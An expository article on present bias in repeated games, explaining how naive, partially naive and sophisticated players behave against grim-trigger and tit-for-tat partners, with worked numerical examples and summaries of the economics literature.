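# Naive Present Bias in Repeated Cooperation: Players Who Mispredict Their Own Future Play

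## Present bias, and three ways of predicting one's own later choices

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to the present, beyond ordinary discounting of the future. A person with present bias may sincerely intend to start saving next month and then not start, because by then next month has become the present. Economists call people with present bias sophisticated if they foresee that they will still have it later, and naive if they expect to be free of it from tomorrow on.

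Most research on the subject concerns one person making decisions alone, about her savings, diet or deadlines. The same traits matter for cooperation between people who deal with each other repeatedly. A player deciding whether to honour an arrangement today has to predict how it will continue, including how she herself will act later.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of such a relationship is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every period two players choose, separately and at the same moment, whether to cooperate or to defect. Their choices fix their payoffs for that period:

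| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 each | player −1, partner 2 |
| **Player defects** | player 2, partner −1 | 0 each |

In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does: 2 rather than 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the partner defects. Two players who care only about that round therefore both defect and get 0, though each would get 1 if both cooperated.

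Future periods can change this. Suppose that if the player defects today, her partner will not cooperate in any later period. She gains 1 now, since she gets 2 instead of 1, and loses 1 in each later period. If she values each period at 0.9 of the one before, those losses add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9, which outweighs the gain of 1. Her reason to cooperate therefore depends entirely on how heavily she weighs the later periods today and on what she believes will happen in them.

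The numbers represent utility, meaning the satisfaction or discomfort a player feels in that period, not money. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in their retrospective *Present Bias*, stress this distinction because people who can borrow and save can move money between dates, so their choices between dated payments reveal little about their impatience.

### The weight of today

Two numbers describe a present-biased player. The long-run discount factor, δ, is the ordinary factor by which value falls from each future period to the next. The present-bias factor, β, lies between 0 and 1 and is an extra discount on every payoff after today. If u₀ is today's payoff, u₁ tomorrow's and so on, then the whole stream is worth, today,

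U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

When β = 1, the extra discount disappears and the formula reduces to standard exponential discounting. Most of the examples below use β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, so the weights on successive periods, starting today, are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.365. Value falls by more than half between today and tomorrow, but only by a tenth between any later period and the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, β halves the 9 points at stake to 4.5, which is still more than 1.

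That steep first step is always the one from the current period to the next, so the player can change her mind as time passes. Suppose she can have 1 point ten periods from now or 1.5 points eleven periods from now. Today the earlier payoff is worth 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, about 0.174, and the later one about 0.235, so she chooses to wait. When the tenth period arrives, the single point is worth 1 and the larger payoff 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675, so she takes the single point, though she has learned nothing new. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate the same reversal with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, virtually everyone would pick the seven hours, but on April 1 most people would put the work off. They appeal to the reader's experience for this and report no experiment on it.

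A lower δ cannot replace β, because noticeable impatience over a day has to come from something that does not compound. The 2015 retrospective illustrates this with a person who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, that 1 percent would compound to a yearly factor of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, and he would care some forty times more about now than about a year from now, which nobody does.

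### From Strotz to O'Donoghue and Rabin

The formal study of the problem begins with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz considers a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over a period of time and chooses the plan that looks best today. If she is free to reconsider, she will generally depart from the plan even when nothing unexpected happens, because the weight she puts on a date depends on how far off it is, and that distance keeps shrinking. She is sure to keep to the plan only if she discounts all future dates at a constant rate. Strotz calls a consumer who fails to notice the problem a "spendthrift". One who notices can bind herself in advance, like Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up in the paper's epigraph, or choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out.

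The β-δ formula came later, in Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), which used it to model altruism between generations, each of which favours itself over all its descendants. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists who worked with animals used hyperbolic discounting, a smooth curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. In his 1994 dissertation, the economist David Laibson applied the β-δ formula to the successive selves of a single person, and present bias then became established in economics.

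For some years, researchers argued little about whether people correctly predict their own later choices. Laibson assumed that they do, while George Akerlof's 1991 work on procrastination assumed that they do not. *Doing It Now or Later* compared the two assumptions in the same problems. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) then analyzed the cases between them in *Choice and Procrastination*, published in a journal in 2001.

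### Sophisticated, naive and partially naive

All this work models a person as a separate decision maker at each date. Today's self controls only today's choice, and each future self will be biased towards her own present. Today's self therefore has to predict her future selves' choices. The predicted present-bias factor, β̂, is the value of β that she expects those selves to have.

A sophisticated player correctly predicts her later present bias, so β̂ = β. A naive player expects to have no present bias after today, so β̂ = 1. A partially naive player expects some but too little, so her β̂ lies between β and 1. With β = 0.5, for instance, her β̂ might be 0.7. All three have the same preferences today and differ only in how much present bias they expect to have later.

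Each type of player chooses on the basis of a forecast of her own later behaviour, which is how a sophisticated player whose present-bias factor really was β̂ would act in each later period. In every period she chooses her best action against that forecast, using her true β. The resulting choices form what O'Donoghue and Rabin call a perception-perfect strategy: in every period the person acts optimally given her current preferences and her beliefs about later behaviour, even if those beliefs are wrong. *Choice and Procrastination* also requires her forecast for a given date to stay the same from one period to the next. Without this requirement, even a sophisticated player could postpone a task for ever by predicting each day that she will do it on a different date.

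Usage varies outside this tradition. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, define naivety by choices alone, without β. Their naive person sometimes expects to pick the better option and then does not, but she never expects to fail where she would succeed. They call any such overestimate strict naivety, whereas other authors use "naive", as in the definitions above, only for people who are completely unaware of their present bias.

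It is hard to establish which type real people resemble. O'Donoghue and Rabin read alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as signs of sophistication, since a naive person would see no need to restrict her own later choices. They read repeated predictions that a diet will start tomorrow as a sign of naivety. Clean measurements of β̂ are scarce. A naive shopper could habitually buy snacks in small packets because she wrongly expects, each time, not to want many, so even this apparent self-protection is not clear evidence of sophistication.

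### Putting off a small task

Asheim (2007), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, gives a small example. A task costs 1 on the day the player does it and brings her 5 the next day. Her β is 0.5 and her δ is 0.8. Doing the task today is worth −1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 1. If she does it tomorrow, she discounts the cost as well, so the value is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−1 + 0.8 × 5) = 1.2. Doing it the day after tomorrow is worth 0.96, and never doing it is worth 0. So she would like to wait one day, but she would rather act now than wait two.

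The naive player thinks that she will have no present bias tomorrow. A player with β = 1 gets 3 from acting at once and 2.4 from waiting another day, so the naive player expects to do the task tomorrow if she waits today. She values that at 1.2, compared with 1 for acting now, so she waits. She reasons the same way every day and never does the task. She ends with 0, although each day she could have had 1, which she would have preferred to 0.

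The sophisticated player knows that tomorrow's self will feel as she does now. If she expects that self to act, she waits. If she expects that self to wait, waiting today would mean a two-day delay, worth 0.96, so she acts today. Her plan therefore alternates between acting and waiting, and she finishes today or tomorrow depending on where the cycle starts. Asheim finds this alternation a little unconvincing and prefers a player who acts with the same probability each day. Here that probability is one half, which makes acting and waiting equally attractive. She then waits one day on average, so she does not delay forever on this account either.

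A partially naive player whose β̂ is above 5/8 is sure that she will act tomorrow, so she procrastinates forever, exactly like the fully naive player. If her β̂ is below 5/8, she correctly predicts her one-day tolerance for delay and behaves like the sophisticated player.

That margin depends on the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in a given situation a forecast close enough to the truth does no harm, but that for any gap between β̂ and β, however small, there is some task the player will put off forever. In a variation on Asheim's numbers, built for this reference, the benefit rises from 5 to 7.4 and β̂ is 0.51, one hundredth above β. Acting today is now worth 1.96 and acting tomorrow 1.968, so she slightly prefers to wait. She expects that tomorrow she will value acting at 2.019 and waiting another day at 2.007, and so will act. Instead she waits every day and loses a payoff of nearly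 2.

O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that a person who keeps breaking her own plans may notice, but they suspect that such learning is slow and does not carry over from one situation to another. Their conjecture seems less plausible for a game of several hundred rounds than for a yearly tax return. Asheim addresses this problem with a different kind of partial naivety. His decision maker believes that her present preferences will persist with some probability, so she can attribute each lapse to bad luck and keep her belief.

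Partially naive people do not always fall between the sophisticated and the fully naive. In *Doing It Now or Later* a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, β is 0.5 and there is no long-run discounting. Without present bias she would skip the worst film and write in week one. The sophisticated person writes in week two. The naive person writes in week four and misses the film she most wanted to see. Sarver (2024), in a set of lecture slides titled *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, works out the cases in between, including β̂ = 0.62. In that case she expects that if she waits, she will put the report off again in week two and write it in week three, missing a film worth 8. Half of 8 is more than 3, so she writes it in week one. Her slightly wrong forecast leaves her better off than an accurate one would.

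### Being impatient, and being wrong about it

Present bias and a wrong forecast of present bias are easy to confuse, since both show up as broken plans. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, adapt two small problems from O'Donoghue and Rabin that separate them. Suppose that a player counts today's costs double, which is equivalent to β = 0.5, and that a chore costs 1 on Thursday and 1.5 on Friday, the last possible day. On Thursday the costs look like 2 and 1.5, so sophisticated and naive players both wait, and both incur a higher cost than necessary. The naive player is wrong about how Friday will feel, but the error changes nothing because she has no choice left to make on Friday, so the loss comes from present bias alone.

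Now suppose the chore can also be done on Saturday, at a cost of 2.25. The naive player waits on Thursday because she expects to do the chore on Friday. But on Friday, doing it immediately feels like a cost of 3, against 2.25 for Saturday, so she puts it off again. The sophisticated player foresees this delay. On Thursday she compares a cost of 2 for doing the chore immediately with 2.25 for Saturday, and does it at once. The two players are equally present-biased, but their outcomes differ because their forecasts differ. The forecast matters only because there is a later decision to mispredict.

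A correct forecast can also do harm. The four-film example shows this if the person has a single free ticket instead of a report to write. Without present bias, she would save the ticket for the film worth 13. If she is naive, she plans to do that, but in week three she gives in and sees the film worth 8. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in in week three, so she would settle for the film worth 5 in week two. Because she foresees that too, she uses the ticket in week one on the film worth 3. Kleinberg and colleagues find the same reversal across a very broad class of planning problems. When the task requires effort, a sophisticated agent's total effort is never more than the optimum multiplied by her bias (twice the optimum in the chore example), while a naive agent's can be exponentially larger as the problem grows. When the task offers rewards, a naive agent always gets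 at least a fixed share of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get almost none of it.

Economists disagree about whether present bias is itself an error. O'Donoghue and Rabin in effect treat it as one, because they judge outcomes by long-run utility, which sets β to 1. Asheim objects that this standard does not respect the person's actual preferences. On either view, a player whose β is 0.5 and who expects it to be 1 tomorrow has a false belief about her future preferences.

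In every case so far, nothing outside the person reacts to her choices. The film programme, for example, is the same whether or not she predicts her own behaviour correctly. A partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma remembers what the player did, may punish or forgive it, and may have her own expectations about what the player will do next. A plan to defect today and cooperate from tomorrow on therefore depends on the partner's reaction as well as on whether the player follows through. Present bias already makes such a player more inclined to defect. The question is what further effect her wrong forecast of her own later choices has when a partner is reacting to her.

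## A partner who never forgives: when the wrong forecast changes nothing

A partner who plays grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects in every later period, whatever the player does to make up for it. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) pairs this strategy with tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, as an example of two strategies that together produce cooperation in every round. The relationship must have no known last round. Otherwise both players would defect in that round, since nothing follows it. Their moves in the round before could then no longer affect the ending, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

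### What one defection costs

While nobody has yet defected, a defection against this partner has the cost worked out earlier: the player gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later period. Today those losses are worth

β(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = βδ/(1 − δ)

so she cooperates if

1 ≤ βδ/(1 − δ).

With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is the 4.5 found earlier, so she cooperates. At that δ, she would cooperate for any β down to 1/9. With δ = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75, so she defects. A player without present bias would still cooperate at δ = 0.6, because she would value the losses at 1.5. Cooperation requires a δ of at least 2/3 when β = 0.5, compared with 1/2 without present bias.

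The predicted present-bias factor, β̂, does not appear in this condition. As long as nobody has defected, tomorrow's self will face the same partner, payoffs and endless future as today's self, so she will face the same choice. If cooperating is worthwhile today, a sophisticated player can expect it to be worthwhile tomorrow. A naive player expects tomorrow's self to weigh the gain of 1 from defecting against a loss of 9, when she will really weigh it against 4.5. A partially naive player with β̂ = 0.7 expects to weigh it against 6.3. Both overestimate the margin but correctly predict that they will cooperate.

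When the condition fails, the naive player's forecast is wrong about the action too, but the mistake doesn't change the outcome. With δ = 0.6, she believes that tomorrow she would compare 1.5 with 1 and cooperate, if the relationship were still intact. But today she compares 1.75 for lasting cooperation with 2 for defecting, and she defects. Her partner never cooperates again, so tomorrow she has no reason to cooperate either. The sophisticated player knows that she would defect tomorrow, so cooperating today is worth only 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 to her, and she defects as well. As with the chore that had to be done by Friday, the naive player mispredicts a choice that she will not have. Against tit-for-tat she could still hope to defect once and then repair the damage, but grim trigger rules that out.

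### Testing one move and testing a whole plan

Grim trigger is only one of many strategies that might sustain cooperation between two players. In *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008) analyzed infinitely repeated games in general, for players who all have the same β and δ and see every past move.

Their main tool is the effective discount factor,

γ = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ).

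γ is the constant discount factor that gives a steady stream of payoffs the same total value as β and δ do. With the standard numbers, γ = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818. A payoff of 1 in every period is then worth 1/(1 − γ) = 5.5, the same as the 1 + 4.5 that β and δ give. The grim-trigger condition is γ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.6, γ is 3/7 and the condition fails.

The equivalence holds only for steady streams. A player with a constant discount factor of 0.818 gives tomorrow a weight of 0.818, while the present-biased player gives it 0.45. The present-biased player's weights fall more slowly, however, and are larger from the eighth period after today. In general γ is smaller than δ. She uses γ to weigh today against the future when she chooses today's move, but she uses δ to weigh next week against what follows it when she thinks about next week's move.

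Because of this difference, there are two ways to test whether a strategy is optimal for a present-biased player. The first considers only changes to today's move. In a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, no player in any situation can gain, by her current preferences, from changing only her present move, given the other players' strategies and what her own strategy prescribes for later. Obara and Park (2015), in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, state the assumption behind this test: a player who deviates today believes that her future selves will return to the strategy. In equilibrium this belief is correct, so she is sophisticated.

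The more demanding test compares whole plans. Chade and colleagues call a strategy profile (one strategy for each player) a sincere subgame perfect equilibrium if, in every situation that could arise, no player prefers a different complete plan for the rest of the game. "Sincere" means that she judges all plans by the preferences she has at that moment. If players discount at a constant rate, the same strategies pass both tests, because whenever a plan of several deviations would benefit a player, a single deviation would too. With present bias this is no longer guaranteed, so a strategy can pass the test of single moves but fail the test of whole plans.

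An example built for this reference shows the gap in the game above, again with δ = 0.9. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and a sophisticated player expects all her future selves to defect at the first opportunity. If she cooperates today, she gets 1 now and 2 tomorrow, which is worth 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.9. If she defects today, she gets 2, so she defects. Tomorrow's self would reason the same way, so her pessimism is correct. She cannot gain by changing any single move, although cooperating throughout would be worth 5.5 to each of her selves. The grim-trigger condition holds easily, but it assumes that she trusts herself to keep cooperating.

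A naive player cannot fall into this trap. She expects tomorrow's self to have no present bias and therefore certainly to cooperate, so today she compares 5.5 with 2. A partially naive player is also safe if her β̂ exceeds 5/9, because she then expects tomorrow's self to cooperate even if all later selves defected. The wrong forecast therefore rules out a bad outcome without changing the best one. How much this matters depends on whether a sophisticated player would keep an expectation that hurts all her selves. It seems more natural that she would settle on cooperation.

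### Why a player who is not tempted today plans no later defection

Chade and colleagues found that a single condition removes the difference between the two tests. A strategy profile has the punishment property if a player who departs from it, even if she gains today, is never better off from the next period on than she would have been by following it. They prove in Theorem 2 that every Strotz–Pollak equilibrium with this property is also a sincere subgame perfect equilibrium.

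Under grim trigger, defecting today gains the player 1 at full weight, against later losses of 9 that β cuts to 4.5, so she cooperates. When she considers cooperating today and defecting tomorrow, β applies to both the gain and the losses, so it cancels and she compares 1 with 9. Since defecting does not tempt her today, when the gain counts most relative to the losses, she does not plan to defect later either.

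The general proof works backwards from the end of a plan. Suppose a plan with finitely many departures looked better to a player today than her prescribed strategy. The self who has to make the last departure would not gain by it, since the strategy is a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium. Today's self gives the immediate gain even less weight relative to the later loss, because δ is larger than γ, and the punishment property guarantees that no later reward makes the departure worthwhile to her. So today's self does at least as well if she drops the last departure from her plan. The same holds for the one before it, and so on until none is left, which contradicts the assumption that the plan was better. The result extends to plans with infinitely many departures, because payoffs in the very distant future are too small to matter.

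Chade and colleagues point out that the theorem fails for players with β above 1, who give the future extra weight. In another example made up for this reference, β = 2 and δ = 0.4. Against a grim-trigger partner, defecting today is worth 2, cooperating for ever is worth 1 + 2 × 0.4/0.6 = 2.33, and cooperating today but defecting tomorrow is worth 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. If this player is naive, she plans each day to defect the next day, keeps putting it off, and so cooperates for ever.

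### From sophisticated players to naive ones

Not every Strotz–Pollak equilibrium has the punishment property, but Chade and colleagues show that an equilibrium with the property can always produce the same sequence of moves. Each player has a worst equilibrium continuation. If the players respond to any departure by switching to the worst continuation for whoever departed, they keep the original path intact, since a player who had no reason to leave it before still has none. Because no equilibrium continuation is worse for that player, a departure never earns a later reward. In the prisoner's dilemma the worst continuation is permanent mutual defection, which is what grim trigger threatens. The punisher loses nothing by carrying out this threat, since defecting is her best reply to a partner who defects.

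Chade and colleagues study sophisticated players, so the extension to naive players is this reference's own inference. A naive player believes that from tomorrow on she will discount at the constant rate δ. Today she also uses that rate to compare payoffs after today, because β scales them all down equally. She therefore expects her future selves to want to do what she now wants them to do. As a result, she chooses the complete plan she likes best today, as if she could bind herself to it. "Sincere" optimality tests this choice. If a strategy passes, a naive player finds no better plan in any situation, makes the prescribed move, and correctly expects to make the prescribed moves later.

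Combined with the result on paths, this implies that naive players can sustain every path that sophisticated players can. The same holds for partially naive players, because a departure that brings no later reward and does not tempt a self with the true β does not tempt one with a higher β̂ either. The argument assumes that each player correctly predicts her partner's strategy and that a player who is indifferent between two plans follows the prescribed one. It does not show that naive players will reach a cooperative path, since permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium for every type.

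A person acting alone has no comparable protection. The film programme in the earlier example is fixed, so she cannot change it if it sets her present self against her later selves. In a repeated game, each player's strategy is part of the other's circumstances, and the players can choose strategies that avoid this conflict. Chade and colleagues stress that this agreement among a player's selves is a result of their analysis of repeated games, and that one cannot assume it for a single decision maker.

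### An equilibrium that rewards the wrong move

Their Example 1 shows what happens without the punishment property. It uses a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, but with β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7, so that γ = 2/3. The equilibrium path starts by favouring player 2 and then partly compensates player 1:

| Period | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects | 2 |
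| 1 | cooperates | defects | 2 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | −1 |
| 3 onwards | cooperates | cooperates | 1 |

Any departure from this path leads to permanent mutual defection, with one exception. If player 2 cooperates in period 1, when she is supposed to defect, the players skip the compensation and cooperate from then on.

If player 2 defects in period 1, she gains 1 immediately, since she gets 2 instead of 1, and loses 2 in the next period, when she gets −1 instead of 1. Her later payoffs are the same either way. In period 1 she weights the next period by βδ = 2/7, so the loss counts as 4/7, which is less than the gain of 1, and she defects. In period 0 the gain and the loss are both in the future, so she discounts the loss relative to the gain only by δ = 6/7. The loss then counts as 12/7 against a gain of 1, and she would like her period-1 self to cooperate.

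Seen from period 0, defecting now and cooperating from period 1 on is worth 2 + 2 = 4, while what will actually happen is worth about 3.80. Chade and colleagues report per-period averages, which here means dividing by 3 to get 4/3 and 62/49. The strategy passes a test of single moves, because in period 1 she does prefer to defect. But in period 0 she would rather plan to cooperate from period 1 on, so the strategy fails a test of whole plans.

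A sophisticated player 2 foresees this and accepts it. A naive player 2 would defect in period 0 expecting to cooperate from period 1 on, but would then defect again. Her moves are the same as the sophisticated player's, since defecting in period 0 is best for her under either forecast. She differs only in her mistaken expectation, which leaves her disappointed by the difference between 4 and 3.80.

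Even this error disappears if the players respond to player 2's cooperation in period 1 as they do to every other departure, with permanent mutual defection. Viewed from period 0, the plan to cooperate in period 1 is then worth only 2 + 2/7, or about 2.29, so she plans to defect, and she does. The path of play does not change. The rule is strange, since it punishes a player for cooperating.

### How much patience cooperation needs

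Naive and sophisticated players may be equally able to sustain cooperation, but present bias still makes it harder for both. Chade and colleagues prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, when players can condition their moves on a public random signal such as a coin toss, a rise in either β or δ never removes an equilibrium payoff and may add new ones. The same holds if β rises and δ falls so that γ stays the same. Impatience concentrated on the present therefore harms cooperation at least as much as the same overall impatience spread evenly over time.

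In some other games, a less biased player can have fewer equilibria. In one example, δ is 0.7 and the worst future that player 2 can face after a deviation is worth 2/11 per period on average. If she deviates, she can guarantee herself 0 today and that future afterwards, which is worth γ × 2/11 to her. With β = 11/21 this comes to 0.1, and an equilibrium exists that gives her exactly 0.1. With β = 12/21 she can guarantee herself about 0.104, so that equilibrium no longer holds. Patience therefore does not always widen the range of possible outcomes. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because its worst punishment is also the equilibrium of a single round.

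With imperfect information, present bias can weaken cooperation before destroying it. Ye, Cheng and McDonald (2017), in *Cartel Trigger Price Strategies and Time Inconsistency*, model a cartel whose members see only a noisy market price. When the price falls below a trigger level, they suspect cheating and return to competitive output for a number of periods. As β falls, the cartel's best option is to set lower prices, produce more and fight longer price wars. Below a critical β, which is lower for firms that are more patient in the long run, the cartel collapses. Grim trigger requires β ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, a threshold that also falls with long-run patience, from 2/3 at δ = 0.6 to 1/9 at δ = 0.9. The paper's results on output depend on a condition that it illustrates with a numerical simulation, so the gradual decline is less firmly established than the grim-trigger thresholds.

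Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 version of the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain essentially any feasible outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the others could hold that player to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that includes permanent cooperation. The original theorem assumes constant discounting, but Chade and colleagues note that the strategies Fudenberg and Maskin used also work with β-δ discounting.

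In *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players*, Bernergård (2011) extends the theorem to preferences in which the discount factor between consecutive periods rises as those periods get further from today. These include β–δ discounting and smoother hyperbolic curves. He measures patience either by the discount factor between today and tomorrow or by the sum of the discount factors for all future periods. For β–δ players the first is βδ, which never exceeds β. The second is βδ/(1 − δ), the quantity in the grim-trigger condition. With β = 0.5, it rises from 4.5 at δ = 0.9 to 49.5 at δ = 0.99. So on the second measure, even a strongly present-biased player can be as patient as the theorem requires if her long-run discount factor is close enough to 1.

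Patience does not remove every effect of present bias, however. Obara and Park study games such as competition between firms over output, where the harshest punishments require all firms to hurt themselves for a time. They find that with β–δ present bias, the worst punishment leaves players with more than the theoretical minimum payoff, even as δ approaches 1. This is consistent with the folk theorem because they consider only equilibria in which all players take the same action as one another in every situation. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma does not depend on punishments that require players to hurt themselves.

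A later version of Bernergård's theorem bears more directly on naive players. Bernergård (2019), in *Self-control problems and the folk theorem*, distinguishes time-consistent players, who keep maximizing the preferences they had at the start, from time-inconsistent players, who maximize their current preferences in each period. The folk theorem holds for both. A naive player expects to keep maximizing today's preferences, but in the next period she maximizes her new ones. The theorem treats the two types separately, so it does not settle what happens when a player expects to be the first type but is the second. For β–δ preferences, the argument from sincere equilibria covers her case, provided that the partner's strategy never rewards a departure later on.

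## A partner who forgives: defecting now and planning to make amends later

A partner who plays tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then repeats the player's last move, so the player can repair a defection. After a defection, the partner defects in the next period. If the player cooperates in that period anyway, she gets −1, and her partner cooperates again from the following period on. Below, "making amends" means cooperating while the partner defects. The numerical examples here were made up for this reference.

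### The plan to defect only once

In the first period, cooperating for ever is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 to the player, as it was against grim trigger. She can also defect today, make amends tomorrow and cooperate from then on. That plan is worth

2 + 0.5 × (−0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 2 + 0.5 × 7.2 = 5.6.

The naive player believes she will carry out this plan because she expects to have no present bias in the future. Making amends tomorrow would then be worth −1 + 9 = 8 to her and waiting another period 7.2, so she is sure she will make amends tomorrow. She is also sure she will not defect again afterwards, since lasting cooperation would be worth 10 and defecting and making amends again only 9.2. With her present bias today, she values defecting at 5.6 and cooperating at 5.5, so she defects.

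In the next period she is still present-biased. Making amends now is worth −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, while making amends one period later is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 8 = 3.6, so she waits, again expecting to act in the following period. She faces the same choice in every later period, so she keeps waiting and cooperation never returns. She gets 2 in the first period and 0 in every period after it, although making amends in any of them would have been worth 3.5 to her at the time.

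She defects for a gain of 0.1 both times, and for the same reason. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating lowers her current payoff by 1 whatever her partner is doing, from 2 to 1 if her partner cooperates and from 0 to −1 if her partner defects. It also raises her payoff in the next period by 2, because her partner will then cooperate instead of defecting. Today she weights that 2 by 0.45, so she compares a loss of 1 with a gain of 0.9. When she considers any later period, β scales the loss and the gain alike, so she compares a loss of 1 with a gain of 1.8. In every period, she therefore wants to defect now and cooperate in all later periods.

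### What a correct forecast changes

A sophisticated player knows that after a defection she would rather make amends one period later (3.6) than at once (3.5), but would rather make them at once than wait two periods (0.5 × 0.81 × 8 = 3.24). One plan that fits both preferences is to wait one period after a defection and then make amends. In the first period she waits because she expects to act in the next. In the next period she acts because, if she didn't, she would wait one more period before trying again, and amends would then be two periods away.

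Seen from the first period of the game, defecting therefore means two periods of mutual or one-sided defection before the repair, not one:

2 + 0.5 × 0.81 × 8 = 5.24.

This is less than 5.5, so she cooperates. She is exactly as impatient as the naive player, but she chooses not to defect because she predicts she would be slow to make amends.

The calculation assumes that she trusts herself to cooperate for as long as her partner does. If she expected all her later selves to defect, that expectation would be self-fulfilling, just as it could be against grim trigger. Even with this trust, more than one plan is possible, just as the sophisticated person's cycle of acting and waiting on a small task could start on either of two days. For such tasks, O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest treating an endless problem as the limit of problems with ever later deadlines, which fixes the starting date. That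 approach doesn't work here because a known last round would unravel cooperation altogether.

For example, she could consistently plan to make amends immediately after her first defection and to wait one period after any later one. The first defection is then worth 5.6, so she defects, makes amends in the next period and cooperates from then on. So sophistication does not guarantee unbroken cooperation. But as long as she trusts herself to keep cooperating once the relationship is restored, she will not postpone amends forever, because making amends now is worth 3.5 and never doing so is worth 0.

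The plan to wait one period lacks the punishment property, which protected naive players under grim trigger. A self who instead makes amends immediately gives up 0.1 as she values payoffs now, but from the next period on she has a cooperating partner and payoffs worth 10 instead of 8. The naive player mistakenly expects her future self to do this.

### How small an error is enough

A partially naive player predicts immediate amends if a self with factor β̂ would pay 1 for a benefit of 2 in the next period, that is, if

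β̂ × 0.9 × 2 ≥ 1, or β̂ ≥ 5/9.

With β̂ = 0.56 she defects, postpones amends forever and ends with 2, exactly like the fully naive player. With β̂ = 0.55 she correctly expects that she would wait one period before making amends, and she can cooperate for the same reason as the sophisticated player.

The jump occurs because delays last whole periods. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe each person by her maximum tolerable delay, the longest delay that she prefers to acting immediately, which is one period here. A person delays forever when she thinks her future tolerance will be at least one period shorter than her present tolerance. A small error in β̂ usually leaves the predicted tolerance unchanged, but a slightly larger error can reduce it from one period to zero.

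In some problems even the smallest error is enough to make a player fail, and greater long-run patience can turn the present game into one of them. Suppose δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The threshold for β̂ falls to 1/(2 × 0.99), about 0.505, so a player with β̂ = 0.51, who could cooperate before, now expects to make amends at once. She compares 50.5 for lasting cooperation with 50.51 for a repaired defection, defects, and ends up with 2. As δ rises, a smaller mistake is enough to make her defect, and she loses more by it. O'Donoghue and Rabin note in passing that more patience can also hurt a partially naive person who has only one task. A fully naive person with a single task becomes less likely to procrastinate as she becomes more patient, but with β = 0.5 the naive player here defects at every δ below 1.

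All this supposes that the player makes definite predictions: amends tomorrow, or amends the day after. She might instead expect each later self to make amends with some constant probability, as in the version of the sophisticated player that Asheim prefers. Then every error matters. For later selves to act at random, they must be indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting is worth −1 + 9β̂ to a self with factor β̂, so waiting must be worth the same to her. Dividing by β̂ gives the value of waiting before any present bias, 9 − 1/β̂. Today's self multiplies this by her true β of 0.5 and gets

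4.5 − 0.5/β̂,

while amends now are worth 4.5 − 1. If β̂ is exactly 0.5, the two are equal. If β̂ is any higher, waiting is better, and she waits in every period. With β̂ = 0.51, for example, she expects each later self to make amends with a probability of about 0.81, values waiting at 3.52 against 3.5, and never acts. The same belief makes the first defection worth 5.52, so she also breaks off cooperation in the first place.

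How seriously to take this result depends on whether random predictions are a sensible model of how people think about themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin knew of it and put it in a footnote, because it makes procrastination trivially easy to produce and they did not find such beliefs realistic. Asheim regards the sudden change in behaviour as a defect in the usual definition of partial naivety. His own definition avoids it by measuring naivety as p, the probability the player gives to her present preferences persisting. Applied to the amends problem, with restored cooperation taken as lasting, his formula has a sophisticated player (p = 0) making amends with probability 7/9 in each period. That probability is 5/9 at p = 0.5 and reaches zero only at p = 7/9, so a slightly naive player of this kind makes amends slightly later on average. The claim that the least naivety destroys cooperation therefore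 depends on particular ways of modelling both naivety and forecasts, while the claim that β̂ above 5/9 destroys it depends only on the way of modelling naivety.

### Putting off the end of a game

Once the player has defected, she must decide when to stop. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem as a centipede game, in which players move in turn and each can either stop the game or let it continue. *Doing it Now, Later, or Never* (Cingiz, Flesch and colleagues, 2016) analyzes centipede games with infinitely many players, each of whom moves once. The players can represent one person's successive selves, so the conflict is among her selves rather than with a partner.

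The leading example is a smoker who can quit on any day. The self who quits gets 1. Today's self gets 2 if a later self quits and 0 if no self ever does. A naive smoker intends to quit later but never does, just as a naive player keeps postponing amends.

Unlike the sophisticated player, the sophisticated smoker has no consistent plan. If no self quits, the first would do better to quit. If exactly one self quits, the next self faces a future in which nobody quits, so she would want to quit too. If two or more quit, the earliest of them would rather leave it to another. Cingiz and colleagues show that randomizing solves the problem only approximately. For any small number ε, each self can quit with probability ε and lose no more than ε compared with her best choice.

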